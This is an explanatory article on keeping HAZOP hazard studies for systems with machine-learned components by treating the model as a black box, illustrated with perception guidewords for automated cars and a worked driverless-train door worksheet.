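# Keeping HAZOP for systems with machine-learned components by treating the model as a black box

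## What is a HAZOP, and why do learned components make it difficult?

A hazard and operability study, or HAZOP, is a structured search for ways a design could go wrong. A team of engineers divides the design into parts and agrees what each part should do. For each part, they work through a short list of prompts, such as "no", "more" and "late", and ask what would happen if the part departed from its purpose in that way. The method began in the chemical industry, where the parts are mostly pipes and vessels, and engineers have since applied it to train protection equipment, robots and software.

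Many systems that engineers now need to study contain machine-learned models. A car's camera system, for instance, may learn to detect pedestrians from example images, without a programmer specifying what a pedestrian looks like. Critics hold that HAZOP does not fit such models. The main reply is to keep the method but treat the model as a black box, studying only its inputs and outputs and leaving the remaining risk to testing, monitoring and safeguards outside the model. Judging that reply requires knowing how an ordinary HAZOP works and what critics think is lost when a system includes a learned model.

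### How a study runs

The team works from a detailed description of the design. For a chemical plant, this is usually a piping and instrumentation diagram, a drawing that shows the pipes, vessels, valves and instruments. The team examines one section of the drawing at a time, called a *node*, and the designer explains its *design intent*. *Hazard and operability studies (HAZOP studies)* (IEC, 2016), the International Electrotechnical Commission's standard for the method, defines design intent as the range of behaviour that the designer wants or specifies. A *deviation* is a departure from that intent. To find deviations, the team pairs a short prompt called a *guideword* with a property of the node. For example, "more" and "temperature" give "temperature too high".

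In New South Wales, Australia, a HAZOP is part of the approval process for potentially hazardous plants. The state Department of Planning's *HAZOP Guidelines* (2011) describe a typical team of about five to eight people, including the design engineers, the person who will run the plant, and a chairperson who knows the method well and is independent of the operator. At least one member must have the authority to approve changes, including expensive ones.

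*The Principled Design of Computer System Safety Analyses* (Pumfrey, 1999) reproduces an example from Trevor Kletz, who was safety adviser at the British company ICI. Pumps move a liquid hydrocarbon from storage to a settling tank, and it then goes to a reactor. A level controller operates a valve that keeps the tank from getting too full or too empty. The node is the line from storage to the tank, and its design intent is to deliver hydrocarbon at the rate that keeps the tank at the right level.

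The team combines the property "flow" with the guideword "no" to get the deviation "no flow". They find two possible causes. The store has no hydrocarbon left, or the transfer pump has stopped, perhaps because its motor failed or it lost power. In either case, the reactor loses its feed and polymer forms in a heat exchanger. The team then checks the drawing for existing safeguards and finds a spare transfer pump, which helps if the working pump breaks but not if the store is empty. So they record actions to ensure good communication with the people who run the storage area and to fit a low-level alarm on the settling tank. The alarm also covers pump failure, so that cause needs no separate action.

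"More" gives several deviations on the same line because the line has several properties. A faulty level control valve, or someone bypassing that valve by mistake, could cause more flow, which would overfill the tank. The actions are a high-level alarm, a check on the size of the overflow, and a procedure for locking off the bypass. Shutting a valve while the pump is running causes more pressure, and the remedy is a kickback line, which lets liquid return from the pump's outlet. More temperature in the store would raise the pressure in the line and the tank, so the team asks for a temperature warning at the store.

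The team judges whether a deviation matters by weighing its likelihood and consequences, mostly from experience, and calls for a numerical analysis only where the risk is large. The New South Wales Department of Planning advises teams to note a hard problem, name someone to deal with it and move on. When the team has applied every guideword to a line, it marks the line as finished and takes the next. At the end, it reviews the drawing as a whole.

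Practitioners disagree about how much of this to write down. Pumfrey argued in 1999 that recording only the hazardous deviations was no longer acceptable for most studies, and that the team should also justify each deviation it accepts. In 2011, the New South Wales Department of Planning considered the shorter record adequate in most cases because it means less work for the secretary. But it said the team should still record safeguards, even where no further action follows, so that nobody later removes one without knowing its purpose.

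*Safety Assessment for Autonomous Systems' Perception Capabilities* (Molloy and McDermid, 2022) starts from a list of eleven standard guidewords. The right-hand column below shows what each can mean in a chemical plant. The last four matter most in batch processes, where the timing and order of steps count.

| Guideword | Meaning | Example in a chemical plant |
|---|---|---|
| No, not | Complete negation of the design intent | No flow when there should be some |
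| More | Quantitative increase | Higher pressure, flow rate or temperature |
| Less | Quantitative decrease | Lower pressure, flow rate or temperature |
| As well as | Qualitative modification or increase | Water or air in the flow as an impurity |
| Part of | Qualitative modification or decrease | One component of a mixture missing |
| Reverse | Logical opposite of the design intent | Liquid flows backwards |
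| Other than, instead | Complete substitution | The wrong material in the line |
| Early | Too soon, relative to clock time | A step starts before the vessel is ready |
| Late | Too late, relative to clock time | Cooling starts after the mixture has overheated |
| Before | Too soon in an order or sequence | The second ingredient goes in ahead of the first |
| After | Too late in an order or sequence | A purge follows the filling that it should precede |

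Some pairings of property and guideword do not make sense. In the grid that Borrelli (2015) gives to students of risk assessment in *HAZOP*, temperature can be too high or too low but has no "reverse". Other pairings are vague, and Pumfrey describes "other than" as a catch-all that the team must interpret carefully to catch what the other guidewords miss.

A HAZOP can miss hazards, although the New South Wales Department of Planning says that, with the right guidewords, the team's questions will "explore every conceivable way in which operation could deviate from the design intention". In *Hazard analysis of human–robot interactions with HAZOP–UML*, Guiochet (2016) adapts the method to robots that work close to people. He acknowledges that no single technique finds all hazards, and that a HAZOP depends heavily on the ability of the people in the room. He also warns that the number of deviations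 can explode. One task of a robot that helps patients to stand up had nine conditions attached to it, and applying six guidewords to each produced 54 possible deviations.

### From pipes to data flows

HAZOP began at ICI, where three people spent four months in 1963 on the design of a new phenol plant, meeting three days a week. At first they looked for alternatives to each feature of the design, and later they looked for deviations instead. The wider profession learned of the method in 1974, when H. G. Lawley published the first paper on it. According to the *HAZOP* entry in the French technical reference work Techniques de l'Ingénieur, three application guides followed between 1976 and 1981, and the first edition of the international standard came out in 2001.

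By then engineers were already applying HAZOP to the computers that ran their plants. One approach was a separate study of the control system, called a computer HAZOP or CHAZOP. The New South Wales Department of Planning recommends considering a CHAZOP for complex control systems because they fail in ways a conventional HAZOP does not usually cover. For example, the failure of a single input/output card can disable several control and information channels at once. A team that finds this can ask for two independent systems, or for the most important circuits to be hard-wired.

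Software Hazard Analysis and Resolution in Design (SHARD) goes further into the program itself. Pumfrey developed it in his thesis at the University of York as a variant of HAZOP for software. Engineers commonly draw a computer system as a set of data flows, as Molloy and McDermid observe, so data flows can naturally take the place of pipes in the analysis. A data flow has fewer properties than a liquid, which has pressure, temperature and composition. The analyst mostly wants to know whether the value arrives and whether it is right, so methods of this family use a simpler set of prompts.

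The signal from a vehicle speed sensor to an electronic gearbox controller is an example of such a flow. Pumfrey uses it to illustrate a related technique that starts from component failures, but the consequences are the same for a HAZOP team. If no signal arrives, the computer calculates a speed of zero, so the controller may select too low a gear and the wheels may lock. If electrical noise adds false pulses, the calculated speed is too high, and the controller may select too high a gear and stall the engine. Each deviation has a short description, and so does the design intent, which is that the calculated speed should match the vehicle's speed.

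The plant and software versions of HAZOP both assume that a problem can arise only where there is some deviation from the intended design, as Qi, Ryan Conmy and colleagues (2022) state in *A Hierarchical HAZOP-Like Safety Analysis for Learning-Enabled Systems*. Somebody must therefore be able to state the intent, since otherwise there is nothing to deviate from. The intent must also be safe, since a part that does exactly what its designer wanted produces no deviation to discuss.

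Even in the chemical industry the second half does not always hold. At the Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, a leak of methyl isocyanate killed more than 1,750 people in December 1984, by Pumfrey's figure. The plant handled this substance because its chosen order of reactions produced it as an intermediate. A different order, from the same raw materials, would have avoided it. A study of the finished pipework would have taken the substance as given. This is one reason for the advice, reported by Pumfrey, to run an earlier HAZOP on large plants, when the designers have fixed only the sequence of reactions. Molloy and McDermid point out more generally that methods built around failures do not explicitly address whether the intended function is safe.

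### What changes with a learned component

A learned component is a part of a system whose behaviour comes from training on data and not from written rules. Written as ordinary software, the level controller in Kletz's plant would contain a line that opens the valve when the level falls below a set height, and an engineer could compare that line with the requirement. To build a pedestrian detector, developers collect images, people label the pedestrians in them, and a training procedure adjusts a very large set of numbers inside the model until its answers agree well enough with the labels. The developers can rarely identify which of these numbers represent "pedestrian".

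Errors therefore have unfamiliar causes. Qi and colleagues studied an underwater vehicle that uses a learned detector to find its dock, and they trace low accuracy to labelling mistakes and missing or incomplete data. Molloy and McDermid show a Tesla that mistook the moon for an amber traffic light, an error that can occur with every part in working order. Many models attach a confidence score to their answers, such as 93 per cent certain that an object is a pedestrian, but Molloy and McDermid caution that these scores are usually not statistically robust and that models are often over-confident about inputs that were rare in their training data.

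Qi and colleagues say these differences make conventional methods, including HAZOP and CHAZOP, "obsolete" for systems with learned components. That word is stronger than their own practice suggests, since the top level of their proposed three-level method largely follows HAZOP. Still, the differences are real, and most of the criticism based on them falls under five objections.

### Five objections

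A HAZOP team looks for departures from a system's intent, but a learned model has no precise written intent to compare against. Its developers did not specify its function line by line, which Molloy and McDermid call a challenge for classical safety engineering. "Detect pedestrians" describes the task but does not define the correct output for a given image.

In a HAZOP, the team asks whether a deviation is possible, such as a valve sticking, and what to do if it happens. For a learned model, the answer to the first question is always yes, because a pedestrian detector, for example, will certainly miss some fraction of pedestrians. Safety depends on how often the model makes such errors and in which conditions, but a HAZOP is a qualitative study and does not produce error rates.

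Learned components have too many possible inputs for any list of guidewords to be run against every case. A pipe has a handful of properties, but a camera image has millions of pixel values, and the street in front of the camera keeps changing. Guiochet raises the same difficulty for testing, since nobody can guarantee that tests have covered all the main scenarios when robots move in unstructured and unknown surroundings.

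A HAZOP examines one design, and IEC requires the completed study to match the final version of that design. But developers retrain their models, and retraining can change a model's behaviour without changing any of the drawings. Molloy and McDermid note that over-the-air updates may change how a car behaves overnight.

A detector chooses from a fixed set of classes, but a language model can write any text. If other software acts on that text, it can trigger actions that nobody listed in advance. The guideword "other than" then covers almost everything the model might produce, so the team has nothing specific to discuss.

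## What does it mean to treat the model as a black box, and who recommends it?

In a black-box HAZOP, the team treats the whole learned component as one node and leaves out questions about its internals, which cause much of the trouble behind the five objections. The team still asks how a wrong output would affect doors, brakes, valves and operators, and HAZOP teams are used to questions of that kind.

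The defence of HAZOP on these terms has five steps:

1. The parts of the system that receive the model's output supply a design intent for it, even where the model has none of its own.
2. The harm that a wrong output does depends on how the system uses the output, and not on why the model erred.
3. A safety study can therefore enter "the model is wrong" as one event and leave its causes alone.
4. Other work deals with that event. Testing estimates how often it happens, monitors detect it in use, and safeguards outside the model limit the harm.
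5. A HAZOP at the model's interfaces, joined to that other work, is enough to justify keeping the method.

### An intent from outside the model

The clearest statement of this position is *Planning for Mistakes*, a chapter of a textbook by Christian Kästner of Carnegie Mellon University. His main example is a driverless train, like those on London's Docklands Light Railway, with a vision model that reports whether anyone is standing in a doorway. Nobody can write down which patterns of pixels amount to a person, but the requirement for door control is simple. The model must report anyone in the doorway before the door starts to close. A HAZOP team can apply guidewords to that requirement much as it would to a flow of liquid, since "no report" and "late report" both have clear meanings.

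Lewis, Ozkaya and colleagues (2026), in *Quality Model for Machine Learning Components*, call such demands "system-derived requirements" and hold that every learned component has them, including one that a team obtains already trained. They sorted quality attributes from international standards and earlier studies into 80 groups, and judged that 65 of these belong to the whole system but place requirements on the component. This is good support for the idea that a system supplies an intent, but only up to a point, because these requirements go beyond the component's basic function, covering things like response time and use of computing resources, and do not settle what counts as a correct answer. Lewis and colleagues also observe that the people who develop a model often never see the system's requirements, especially when they work in a separate team or for a contractor. In that case, somebody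 still has to write down the system's intent and pass it on to them.

The step works better when the model's output is narrow. *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), written by the safety consultancy Adelard for the UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation, sorts AI systems into four levels of autonomy: information, advice, limited control and full autonomy. Under limited control, the model might set a single actuator. An analyst can have some confidence that the list of possible failures is complete, because a wrong output is a false alarm, a missed detection, or a value that is too high or too low. Under full autonomy, the system plans sequences of actions that affect several other systems. Adelard considers it unlikely that anyone could identify all of those actions, let alone pick out the safe ones. So the claim that the system supplies an intent is strong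 for a doorway detector but much weaker for an AI agent that runs part of a plant.

### The model's failure as a basic event

The doorway example also shows why a study might ignore the cause of an error. The model may miss a child because the picture was too dark or because its training images contained only adults. In both cases, the door control receives the message that the doorway is clear, and the door closes.

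Kästner builds this idea into a *fault tree*, a diagram that starts from one unwanted event and works backwards to the things that could bring it about. At each step, the analyst marks whether the event above needs all of the events below it ("and") or just one of them ("or"). A *basic event* is one that the analyst does not break down any further. On Kästner's train, the unwanted event is that the door traps a passenger. Leaving aside the condition that someone is standing there, his tree comes to this:

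Trapped passenger = manual override OR [(wrong prediction OR camera failure OR bad lighting) AND (pressure sensor failure OR crash of the sensor's software)]

An analyst could go on to ask why the pressure sensor failed or why the lighting was bad, but Kästner recommends treating the wrong prediction "as a basic event, without further decomposition". His reason is that people can speculate about why a model erred but can rarely attribute the error to a precise cause.

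The tree is still useful after that. A *minimal cut set* is a combination of basic events that together cause the failure, where the passenger would be safe if any one of them had not happened. This tree has seven. The manual override is one by itself, and each of the other six pairs one of the three vision failures with one of the two pressure sensor failures. Kästner then changes the design to add events to the sets or reduce the number of sets. With a second pressure sensor, both sensors would have to malfunction at the same time as the vision system. If the door also stays open whenever the sensor's software stops responding, a software crash can no longer contribute to the failure. That change alone would reduce the original tree's seven sets to four. This analysis doesn't require knowing why the vision model errs.

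To detect errors and limit harm, Kästner again looks outside the model. A fenced track keeps most obstacles away from the train, and platform doors keep passengers off the rails. He also describes a design in which one component acts (the "doer") and another can overrule it (the "checker"). A learned model might control the train's speed while a separate safety controller reads a gyro sensor and brakes if the train leans too far in a curve. The checker measures an effect of the speed, not whether the speed was right. This arrangement is common because, as Kästner points out, there might be little need for the model if another part of the system could easily determine the right answer. Evidence is needed to show how well such monitors and safeguards work.

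### Errors that do not happen at random

In many fault trees, the analyst gives each basic event a probability and multiplies the probabilities of events that must occur together. Kästner warns against treating a model's errors this way. A steel axle breaks more or less independently of the other axles, so engineers can reason about the chance that several will break. But a trained model usually gives the same wrong answer to the same input, and its errors may cluster on particular kinds of input. His example is an obstacle detector that is right 99.99 per cent of the time but consistently misses wheelchair users.

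Average accuracy can hide a much higher risk to one group. Suppose, for illustration, that one in 10,000 people who stand in the doorway uses a wheelchair, and that the model misses all of these people and nobody else. Its average accuracy is then 99.99 per cent. If the pressure sensor fails once in 1,000 closings, multiplying the two rates gives one trapped passenger for every 10 million people in the doorway. For a person in a wheelchair, the chance is one in 1,000. If the same train runs to a hospital where one passenger in 100 uses a wheelchair, the overall rate rises a hundredfold, although the model and sensor are unchanged.

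Clustering also weakens redundancy, which is the usual way to lengthen a cut set. Two copies of the same vision model will typically miss the same people, and Kästner adds that even separately trained models tend to make similar mistakes if they learned from the same data. One unusual passenger may therefore cause both of the failures that the fault tree requires. An attacker can also cause errors, for example by putting a sticker on the platform that the model always mistakes for an obstacle, so that the train cannot leave.

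Adelard comes to a different practical conclusion. It accepts that a model's failures are systematic in principle, meaning that particular inputs produce them, but finds it more practical to treat them as random because nobody can say precisely which inputs those are. The two positions are partly compatible. The situations a train meets vary by chance, so a fixed model will make errors at some rate. That rate holds only as long as the operational profile, meaning how often each kind of situation occurs, stays the same. Adelard likewise ties any claim about a model's performance to the distribution of its inputs.

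Kästner is still the more cautious of the two. He advises designers to assume that they cannot accurately predict even how often the model will make mistakes. He thinks that counting errors in real use gives a better estimate than testing before release, but that today's errors may not be typical of future ones. This matters for the defence because the person who makes the best case for the basic event also doubts that anyone can reliably estimate how often it will occur. His doubt affects the step that relies on testing to find the frequency of errors, but not the design changes to the doors, which reduce the harm whatever the error rate.

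### How far inside the model to look

In the strict version of the black-box treatment, the team asks nothing about what lies behind the interface, but it can still distinguish between kinds of error. Kästner illustrates this with failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA), a method that lists the ways each component can fail and then traces the consequences. For a model that suggests replies to emails, he thinks "wrong prediction" may be too coarse. A reply can be off topic, incomprehensible, misspelled, impolite, offensive, gender-biased or late, and each of these may have its own harms and remedies. For example, a list of banned words will catch some offensive replies but won't help with late ones. Kästner's list describes the output as a reader of the email would see it, so the team can still treat the model as a black box.

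A looser version of the black-box approach also examines how the model was developed. Kästner himself moves towards it when he discusses HAZOP. He suggests applying guidewords to the training data, the training process and the monitoring system as well as to the model's output, which raises questions about wrong labels, too little data or missing monitoring. He also mentions guidewords that researchers have proposed specifically for machine learning, such as "invalid", "perturbed" and "incapable". Qi and colleagues go further with their three-level method.

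The two versions serve different purposes. A team that discovers that nobody checks the labels can fix the problem and probably get a better model, but it still has to keep "wrong prediction" in the fault tree and the safeguards in place. Guidewords suit the trained model badly because the numbers inside it have no stated purpose, but they work reasonably well on the training process. People label data for a stated purpose, so "every pedestrian has a correct label" is a design intent in the ordinary sense. A team can therefore extend its study to the training process without giving up the reasons for treating the trained model as a black box.

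Treating the model as a black box does not require using HAZOP, however. In *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025), Hong, Timperley and Kästner also regard the model as an inherently unreliable module, but they adapt System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which looks for unsafe control actions and interactions instead of deviating parts. They chose STPA because it suits very complex systems, works early in development and takes account of people as well as technology. Their example is a chat assistant that recommends hiking trails. With a language model's help, they listed 20 stakeholder groups, 145 losses those groups could suffer, and 1,159 hazards, which they merged into 50. One of these is that users cannot withdraw their consent to data collection, a hazard that exists even if every recommendation is right.

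The paper illustrates STPA on only one small application, so it is not evidence that STPA finds more than a HAZOP would. But it does expose a gap in the argument for keeping HAZOP. The first four steps justify treating the model as a black box under any hazard method, so engineers need a further reason to keep HAZOP in particular, such as their teams' existing experience with it.

### Advice to regulators and governments

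Adelard advises engineers to consider the whole system, including its people, before they focus hazard analysis on the AI component. Its reason is that they are very unlikely to gain enough confidence in the component itself, so any case for using it will mainly have to be a case about the system around it. That case can make three kinds of claim:

- The system can tolerate the failure, because no output of the model can lead to a hazard.
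- The failure could lead to a hazard, but other components or human supervisors prevent it.
- The failure could lead to a hazard, but the use of AI removes or reduces greater risks, and the remaining risk is as low as reasonably practicable, which is the test that British safety regulation applies.

The first two claims fit the defence closely. A designer might cap a model's output, or fit a valve that physically cannot open beyond a safe flow rate. But Adelard cautions that a random number generator behind the same cap would be equally safe. Showing that the limits work is therefore not enough to justify using the model, and the operator must also explain why it is better than a conventional component. The third claim goes beyond the defence. Under it, some hazards can remain because the AI does more good elsewhere, for instance by taking over a task that would expose a worker to radiation.

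Adelard proposes a procedure that includes HAZOP. Analysts first define the system's boundary and model the system from several viewpoints. They then apply HAZOP guidewords to its components and data flows, and finally decide which risks to accept and when to repeat the analysis. Adelard wants the system model to extend beyond the machine-learned component's interfaces to the data, training and other upstream work that shapes the component's behaviour. Analysts should also look for known AI "pathologies" (unwanted behaviours such as a language model's plausible but false answers) and for problems in how people use the system, such as an operator trusting it too much.

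Adelard also has doubts about the method. Many ways of identifying hazards depend on knowing how each component responds to its inputs and how it can fail, and both are usually unknown for an AI component. In its view, this undermines any claim to have identified all the hazards. It leaves to future research how far HAZOP and similar techniques apply to such systems and what changes they need. The advice commissioned by the nuclear regulator is therefore to use HAZOP on the system while it remains unsettled whether HAZOP suits it, which is well short of endorsing the defence.

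In the United States, the National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) starts from the similar premise that perception systems built with machine learning "will never be perfect", so the system's design has to allow for their errors. When designers set a target for a component's accuracy, they weigh collecting more data against handling errors elsewhere in the system. The National Academies also want the system to act on the model's uncertainty. If a car's vision model cannot identify an object 100 metres ahead, the car should slow down and move closer, so that the model may be able to recognise it.

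That behaviour is compatible with a black box as long as the uncertainty is one of the outputs. The component must then report figures that match reality, so that when it claims to be 99 per cent sure, it is right 99 per cent of the time. Other demands from the National Academies reach behind the interface:

- Designers should specify how much training data each component needs and what kinds of variation the data must contain.
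- Each component should have its own detector for unfamiliar inputs.
- Engineers should check that the model has not learned an accidental shortcut. One system for telling bears from dogs relied on the snow in the background.

Some checks for shortcuts need only the model's inputs and outputs, for example changing the background of a picture and seeing whether the answer changes. But the National Academies also want components that can provide explanations, so that engineers can examine which parts of an image led to the answer, though they say this needs further advances. Adelard doubts that explanations help operators, because it does not consider the output of current "explainable AI" methods to be reliably correct and understandable.

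The National Academies and the defence differ more fundamentally over the model's errors. The defence takes them as given and arranges the system around them. The National Academies conclude that current learned components fall short of safety-critical standards because they discount rare events, and that developers must redesign them to keep a verified level of accuracy throughout the conditions in which they operate. On that view, safeguards outside the model are necessary, but they do not make it acceptable for a component to fail in rare conditions.

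### International standards

The main international document on the general subject is ISO/IEC TR 5469, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024). As a technical report, it gives information but does not set requirements. It covers AI inside a safety function, safety functions without AI that guard AI-controlled equipment, and AI that engineers use to design safety functions. The black-box approach fits guarded equipment best, because a conventional safeguard is there to stop a model error from causing harm. When the model performs the safety function itself, an error removes the protection, so the team has to find another safeguard or rely heavily on the model's measured performance.

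ISO/PAS 8800, also from 2024, applies to road vehicles. Adelard summarises its aim as controlling the risk of unsafe behaviour at the level of the whole vehicle. The causes it covers include "output insufficiencies", which can include a model giving an inadequate answer although no part has broken. This is close to treating the model as a black box. But ISO/PAS 8800 also describes safety-related properties of the AI system that a manufacturer can use in its safety argument, so it covers more than behaviour at the interface.

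The ISO/IEC TS 22440 series is meant to add requirements to the guidance. It has separate parts for requirements, guidance and examples of application. According to BSI, the British standards body, the series applies to all types of AI and includes specific detail on machine learning. ISO/IEC registered the requirements part as a project in May 2024. The examples part was still a committee draft, an early version on which national standards bodies comment, when the comment period closed on 11 April 2026. The examples are the part most likely to show how far behind the interface an assessor will expect a hazard study to go.

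## How is a HAZOP carried out at the interfaces of a learned model?

In a black-box HAZOP, the team draws the system with the learned model as one node and writes down what the receiving part of the system needs from each output. Then it applies the guidewords to those outputs, follows each deviation downstream in a stated scenario, and writes a safety requirement wherever the deviation could cause harm. Molloy and McDermid developed a method of this kind for the perception systems of cars that do some or all of the driving. Their tables show what the steps produce and how a team can get a step wrong.

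### Drawing the flows

Molloy and McDermid divide an automated vehicle into four elements: sense, understand, decide and act. Cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser light) supply the data. Software, much of it learned, turns the data into a "world model", the vehicle's internal picture of the lane, other road users and signals. The decision software uses that picture to choose a path.

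The analysts treat sensing and understanding as one block and study its output, a world model, at the boundary with the decision software. The decision software has no other source to check the world model against, so it has to treat it as true. A correct decision rule can therefore produce an unsafe action if the world model is wrong enough.

Molloy and McDermid assume that analysts have already examined the whole vehicle and listed its hazards before starting the HAZOP at this boundary, using simple prompts about functions that are missing, unwanted or wrong. For example, if the car brakes hard with nothing in front of it, the vehicle behind may hit it. That hazard limits how often the perception system may report obstacles that do not exist. The analysts then use the HAZOP to look for other ways in which the perception output could lead to the listed hazards. Molloy and McDermid advise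 waiting until the developers have chosen the sensors and the general type of model, so that the study matches the real design.

### Stating what the receiver needs

Molloy and McDermid describe each scenario on a standard form that records the type of road, the goal, the conditions that must hold at the start, the trigger, the steps that should follow, and what counts as success or failure. Their first form covers lane centring on a road with recognised lane lines, which may be a motorway, an A road or a town street. The scenario succeeds if the car's speed and steering keep it in the centre of its lane, and fails if the car leaves the lane or the carriageway. If the car cannot detect the lane, it should report this to the driver.

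The design intent follows from this form, and it is that the output must describe the road well enough for the steering to succeed. Every world model is slightly wrong, because signals take time to reach the sensors, software takes time to process them, and sensors have limited resolution, so the team still has to decide how much error is acceptable.

Molloy and McDermid define a *hazardous internal system state*, which arises when the vehicle's picture of its surroundings, or of itself, differs significantly from reality. A pedestrian shown a few centimetres out of place would not normally qualify, but a pedestrian missing from the picture could. Similarly, a car that wrongly records its brakes as working may choose a speed from which it cannot stop.

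### Ten guidewords for perception

Software versions of HAZOP assume simple flows, such as a single number. A camera image carries much more information, so Molloy and McDermid reviewed the eleven standard guidewords. They dropped "before" and "after" because the decision software depends on what the picture contains, not on the order in which the elements entered it. "Reverse" made no sense as data flowing back to the sensor, so they used it to mean a change of sign. They also added "intermittent", for a total of ten guidewords.

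| Guideword | Meaning for a perception system |
|---|---|
| No, not | Misses a relevant element of the scene |
| More | Reports more elements than are relevant |
| Less | Reports fewer elements than are relevant |
| As well as | Reports an element that is not there |
| Part of | Fails to report an element that is there |
| Other than, instead | Puts an element in the wrong class, such as a pedestrian reported as a fixed object |
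| Reverse | Gets the sign of a value wrong, such as a pedestrian reported as moving away when approaching |
| Early | Identifies an object sooner than safety requires, perhaps causing an unnecessary reaction |
| Late | Identifies an object too late for safe behaviour |
| Intermittent | Reports an element in some images and not in others, or keeps changing its class |

"Intermittent" covers cases where the system identifies an object, misses it, then identifies it again. Molloy and McDermid accept that this could count as a special case of "no", but they gave it a separate guideword because experience of malfunctions in perception systems persuaded them that teams should discuss it explicitly. The receiver may also react differently to a flickering report than to a steady omission, as the Tempe crash discussed below shows.

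Several of the other guidewords overlap. "No", "less" and "part of" all describe things the system failed to report, while "more" and "as well as" describe things it reported wrongly. Molloy and McDermid suggest that with experience these may reduce to "false negative" and "false positive", although "more" and "less" could still help where the system miscounts objects of the same kind. Until then, when a guideword adds nothing new, a team can note that and move on.

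### Following a deviation downstream

Many deviations turn out to be harmless. In one of Molloy and McDermid's examples, the software missed several pedestrians in a picture of a level crossing. One pedestrian was partly hidden behind a person the software did detect, and trees partly hid two others. Molloy and McDermid consider the behaviour arguably safe because the software had found the person most exposed to danger. In another example, a Tesla's display showed a crossing truck where there was only a cloud formation. They think this was unlikely to be hazardous because the false truck would disappear as the car moved on. The team can make such judgements only if it knows the scenario and the design of the rest of the system.

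Each row of the tables records the function, the piece of information, the guideword, the deviation, the hazard, the driving situation, the consequences and the possible causes. The same deviation can have different consequences in different driving situations. Suppose that cruise control receives an overestimate of its speed relative to the vehicle ahead and leaves a larger gap. On a motorway, another vehicle may cut into the gap. On an A road, traffic builds up behind and frustrated drivers overtake. The error makes the road more dangerous even if the car itself never hits anything.

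The tables for camera-based lane centring cover six pieces of information, including the drivable area, the lane markings and the curvature of the lane ahead. The tables for radar-based cruise control cover the distance and relative speed of the vehicle ahead and the car's own speed and acceleration. For each of the 46 deviations in these tables, "incorrect interpretation" of camera or radar data is listed as one cause, usually beside a malfunctioning sensor and a value out of range. This is what the defence's advice to enter "the model is wrong" as a single event looks like on a worksheet. Because the causes hardly vary from row to row, most of the useful information is in the columns for hazards and consequences.

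The value of those columns depends on careful tracing. An appendix extends the method to automatic emergency braking, which uses the distance to the vehicle ahead. If the radar overstates that distance, the car will brake too late. But one table lists the effect as early braking that may frustrate the driver, and lists late braking and a possible collision as the effects of understating the distance. A summary table in the same appendix correctly lists an overstated distance as a cause of late braking. A team relying on the first table would put its effort into the less dangerous error. The mistake has nothing to do with machine learning, and a second person checking the rows would probably catch it.

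### Writing a safety requirement

Molloy and McDermid leave the safety requirements out of their tables and discuss a few examples in the text. A wrong relative speed leads to a requirement for accuracy within some margin. Applying the guide word "reverse" to distance would place the vehicle in front somewhere behind the radar or inside the car, so the system should detect and reject such values. They say this may seem obvious, but they know of a medical device that contributed to two deaths partly because it did not respond to impossible values. A missing collision warning leads to requirements that sensors diagnose their own failures or be checked against each other.

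A row on lane curvature can lead to a numerical requirement. A car going round a bend has a sideways acceleration of *v*²/*r*, where *v* is its speed and *r* the radius of the bend. Molloy and McDermid cite a United Nations rule that limits this to 3 metres per second squared in normal operation. On a bend of radius 200 metres, the highest speed within the limit is √(3 × 200), or about 24.5 metres per second (88 km/h).

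The guide word "less", applied to curvature, means that the model reports a gentler bend than the real one. If it reports a radius of 300 metres, the car may choose a speed of √(3 × 300) = 30 metres per second (108 km/h). On the real bend, with its radius of 200 metres, the sideways acceleration is then 30² ÷ 200 = 4.5 metres per second squared. In general, the sideways acceleration is 3 times the reported radius divided by the true radius. If the designers will accept no more than 4, the reported radius must never exceed the true one by more than a third. This requirement concerns only the model's output, and testers can check it on real bends.

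Other requirements that Molloy and McDermid mention go further into the model's development, covering the choice of training data and the loss function, which is the measure of error that training reduces. They recommend training data from places with fewer straight lines and right angles, because researchers have found that some geometric illusions that fool people can also fool image models. They also recommend accurate lidar or radar, which may overcome such illusions without changing the model.

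### A worked example: the train door

*Planning for Mistakes* describes a driverless train that uses a camera model to monitor the doorway and a pressure sensor as backup. This train can serve as the example, but a full worksheet needs more detail about the design.

Suppose the model sends the door controller one of three messages, "person", "object" or "clear", ten times a second. When boarding time ends, the controller closes the door if the message is "clear". A pressure strip along the edge of the door reopens it on contact, and a remote operator can override the controls. The controller needs to receive "person" or "object" whenever anything is in the door's path, and "clear" when nothing is, in time to act on the message.

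In the scenario, the train is standing at a crowded platform at night. The boarding time has just ended, but a passenger with a dog is still boarding. The study succeeds for this scenario if the door closes only after the passenger and the dog are inside.

| Guideword | Deviation | What follows | Safeguard already there | Safety requirement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No (message) | Nothing reaches the controller | If it treats silence as "clear", the door closes on the passenger | Pressure strip | The door stays open unless there is a current "clear" |
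| No (detection) | "Clear" with the passenger in the doorway | The door closes on the passenger | Pressure strip | The strip reopens the door whatever the model reports |
| As well as | "Person" when a reflection is all there is | The train is delayed and the operator overrides the controls | None once the operator has turned off the strip | An override applies to one door for one closing and leaves the strip working |
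| Part of | The model detects the passenger and dog but not the lead between them | Once both are clear, the door closes on the lead | Pressure strip, if the lead presses hard enough | The strip must react to thin straps and leads |
| Other than | "Object" for a passenger bending over a bag | A controller that waits only for "person" closes the door | Pressure strip | Anything in the doorway holds the door |
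| Early | "Clear" from an image taken before the passenger stepped in | The door closes on the passenger | Pressure strip | The controller rejects old images |
| Late | "Person" arrives after the door has begun to close | The door keeps moving | Pressure strip | A "person" or "object" message reopens a moving door |
| Intermittent | "Person", then "clear", then "person" as others pass the camera | A single "clear" releases the door | Pressure strip | The door closes only after a full second of "clear" |

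The remaining guidewords add little here. One person is enough to hold the door, so counting too many or too few people rarely matters. "Reverse" could mean that a software update swapped the codes for "person" and "clear". The door would then behave as if the model had missed the passenger, but engineers could catch the fault by running a test image each time the system starts.

The worksheet divides wrong predictions, which Kästner's fault tree treats as one event, by how the error reaches the controller. This is useful because the remedies differ. Changes to the controller deal with old images, late messages, flickering reports and wrong classes, but if the model's output stays "clear" while someone is in the doorway, the strip is the only protection.

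Seven of the eight rows rely on the strip. The HAZOP shows this dependence but does not estimate how often the model and the strip will fail together. The exception is the false detection. Frequent false detections would give operators a reason to override the safety systems, which in Kästner's fault tree is enough by itself to trap a passenger. Requirements can also conflict. Waiting for a full second of "clear" protects against flickering reports, but one false "person" then delays the door for longer, which may lead to more overrides.

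### Other guidewords and other worksheets

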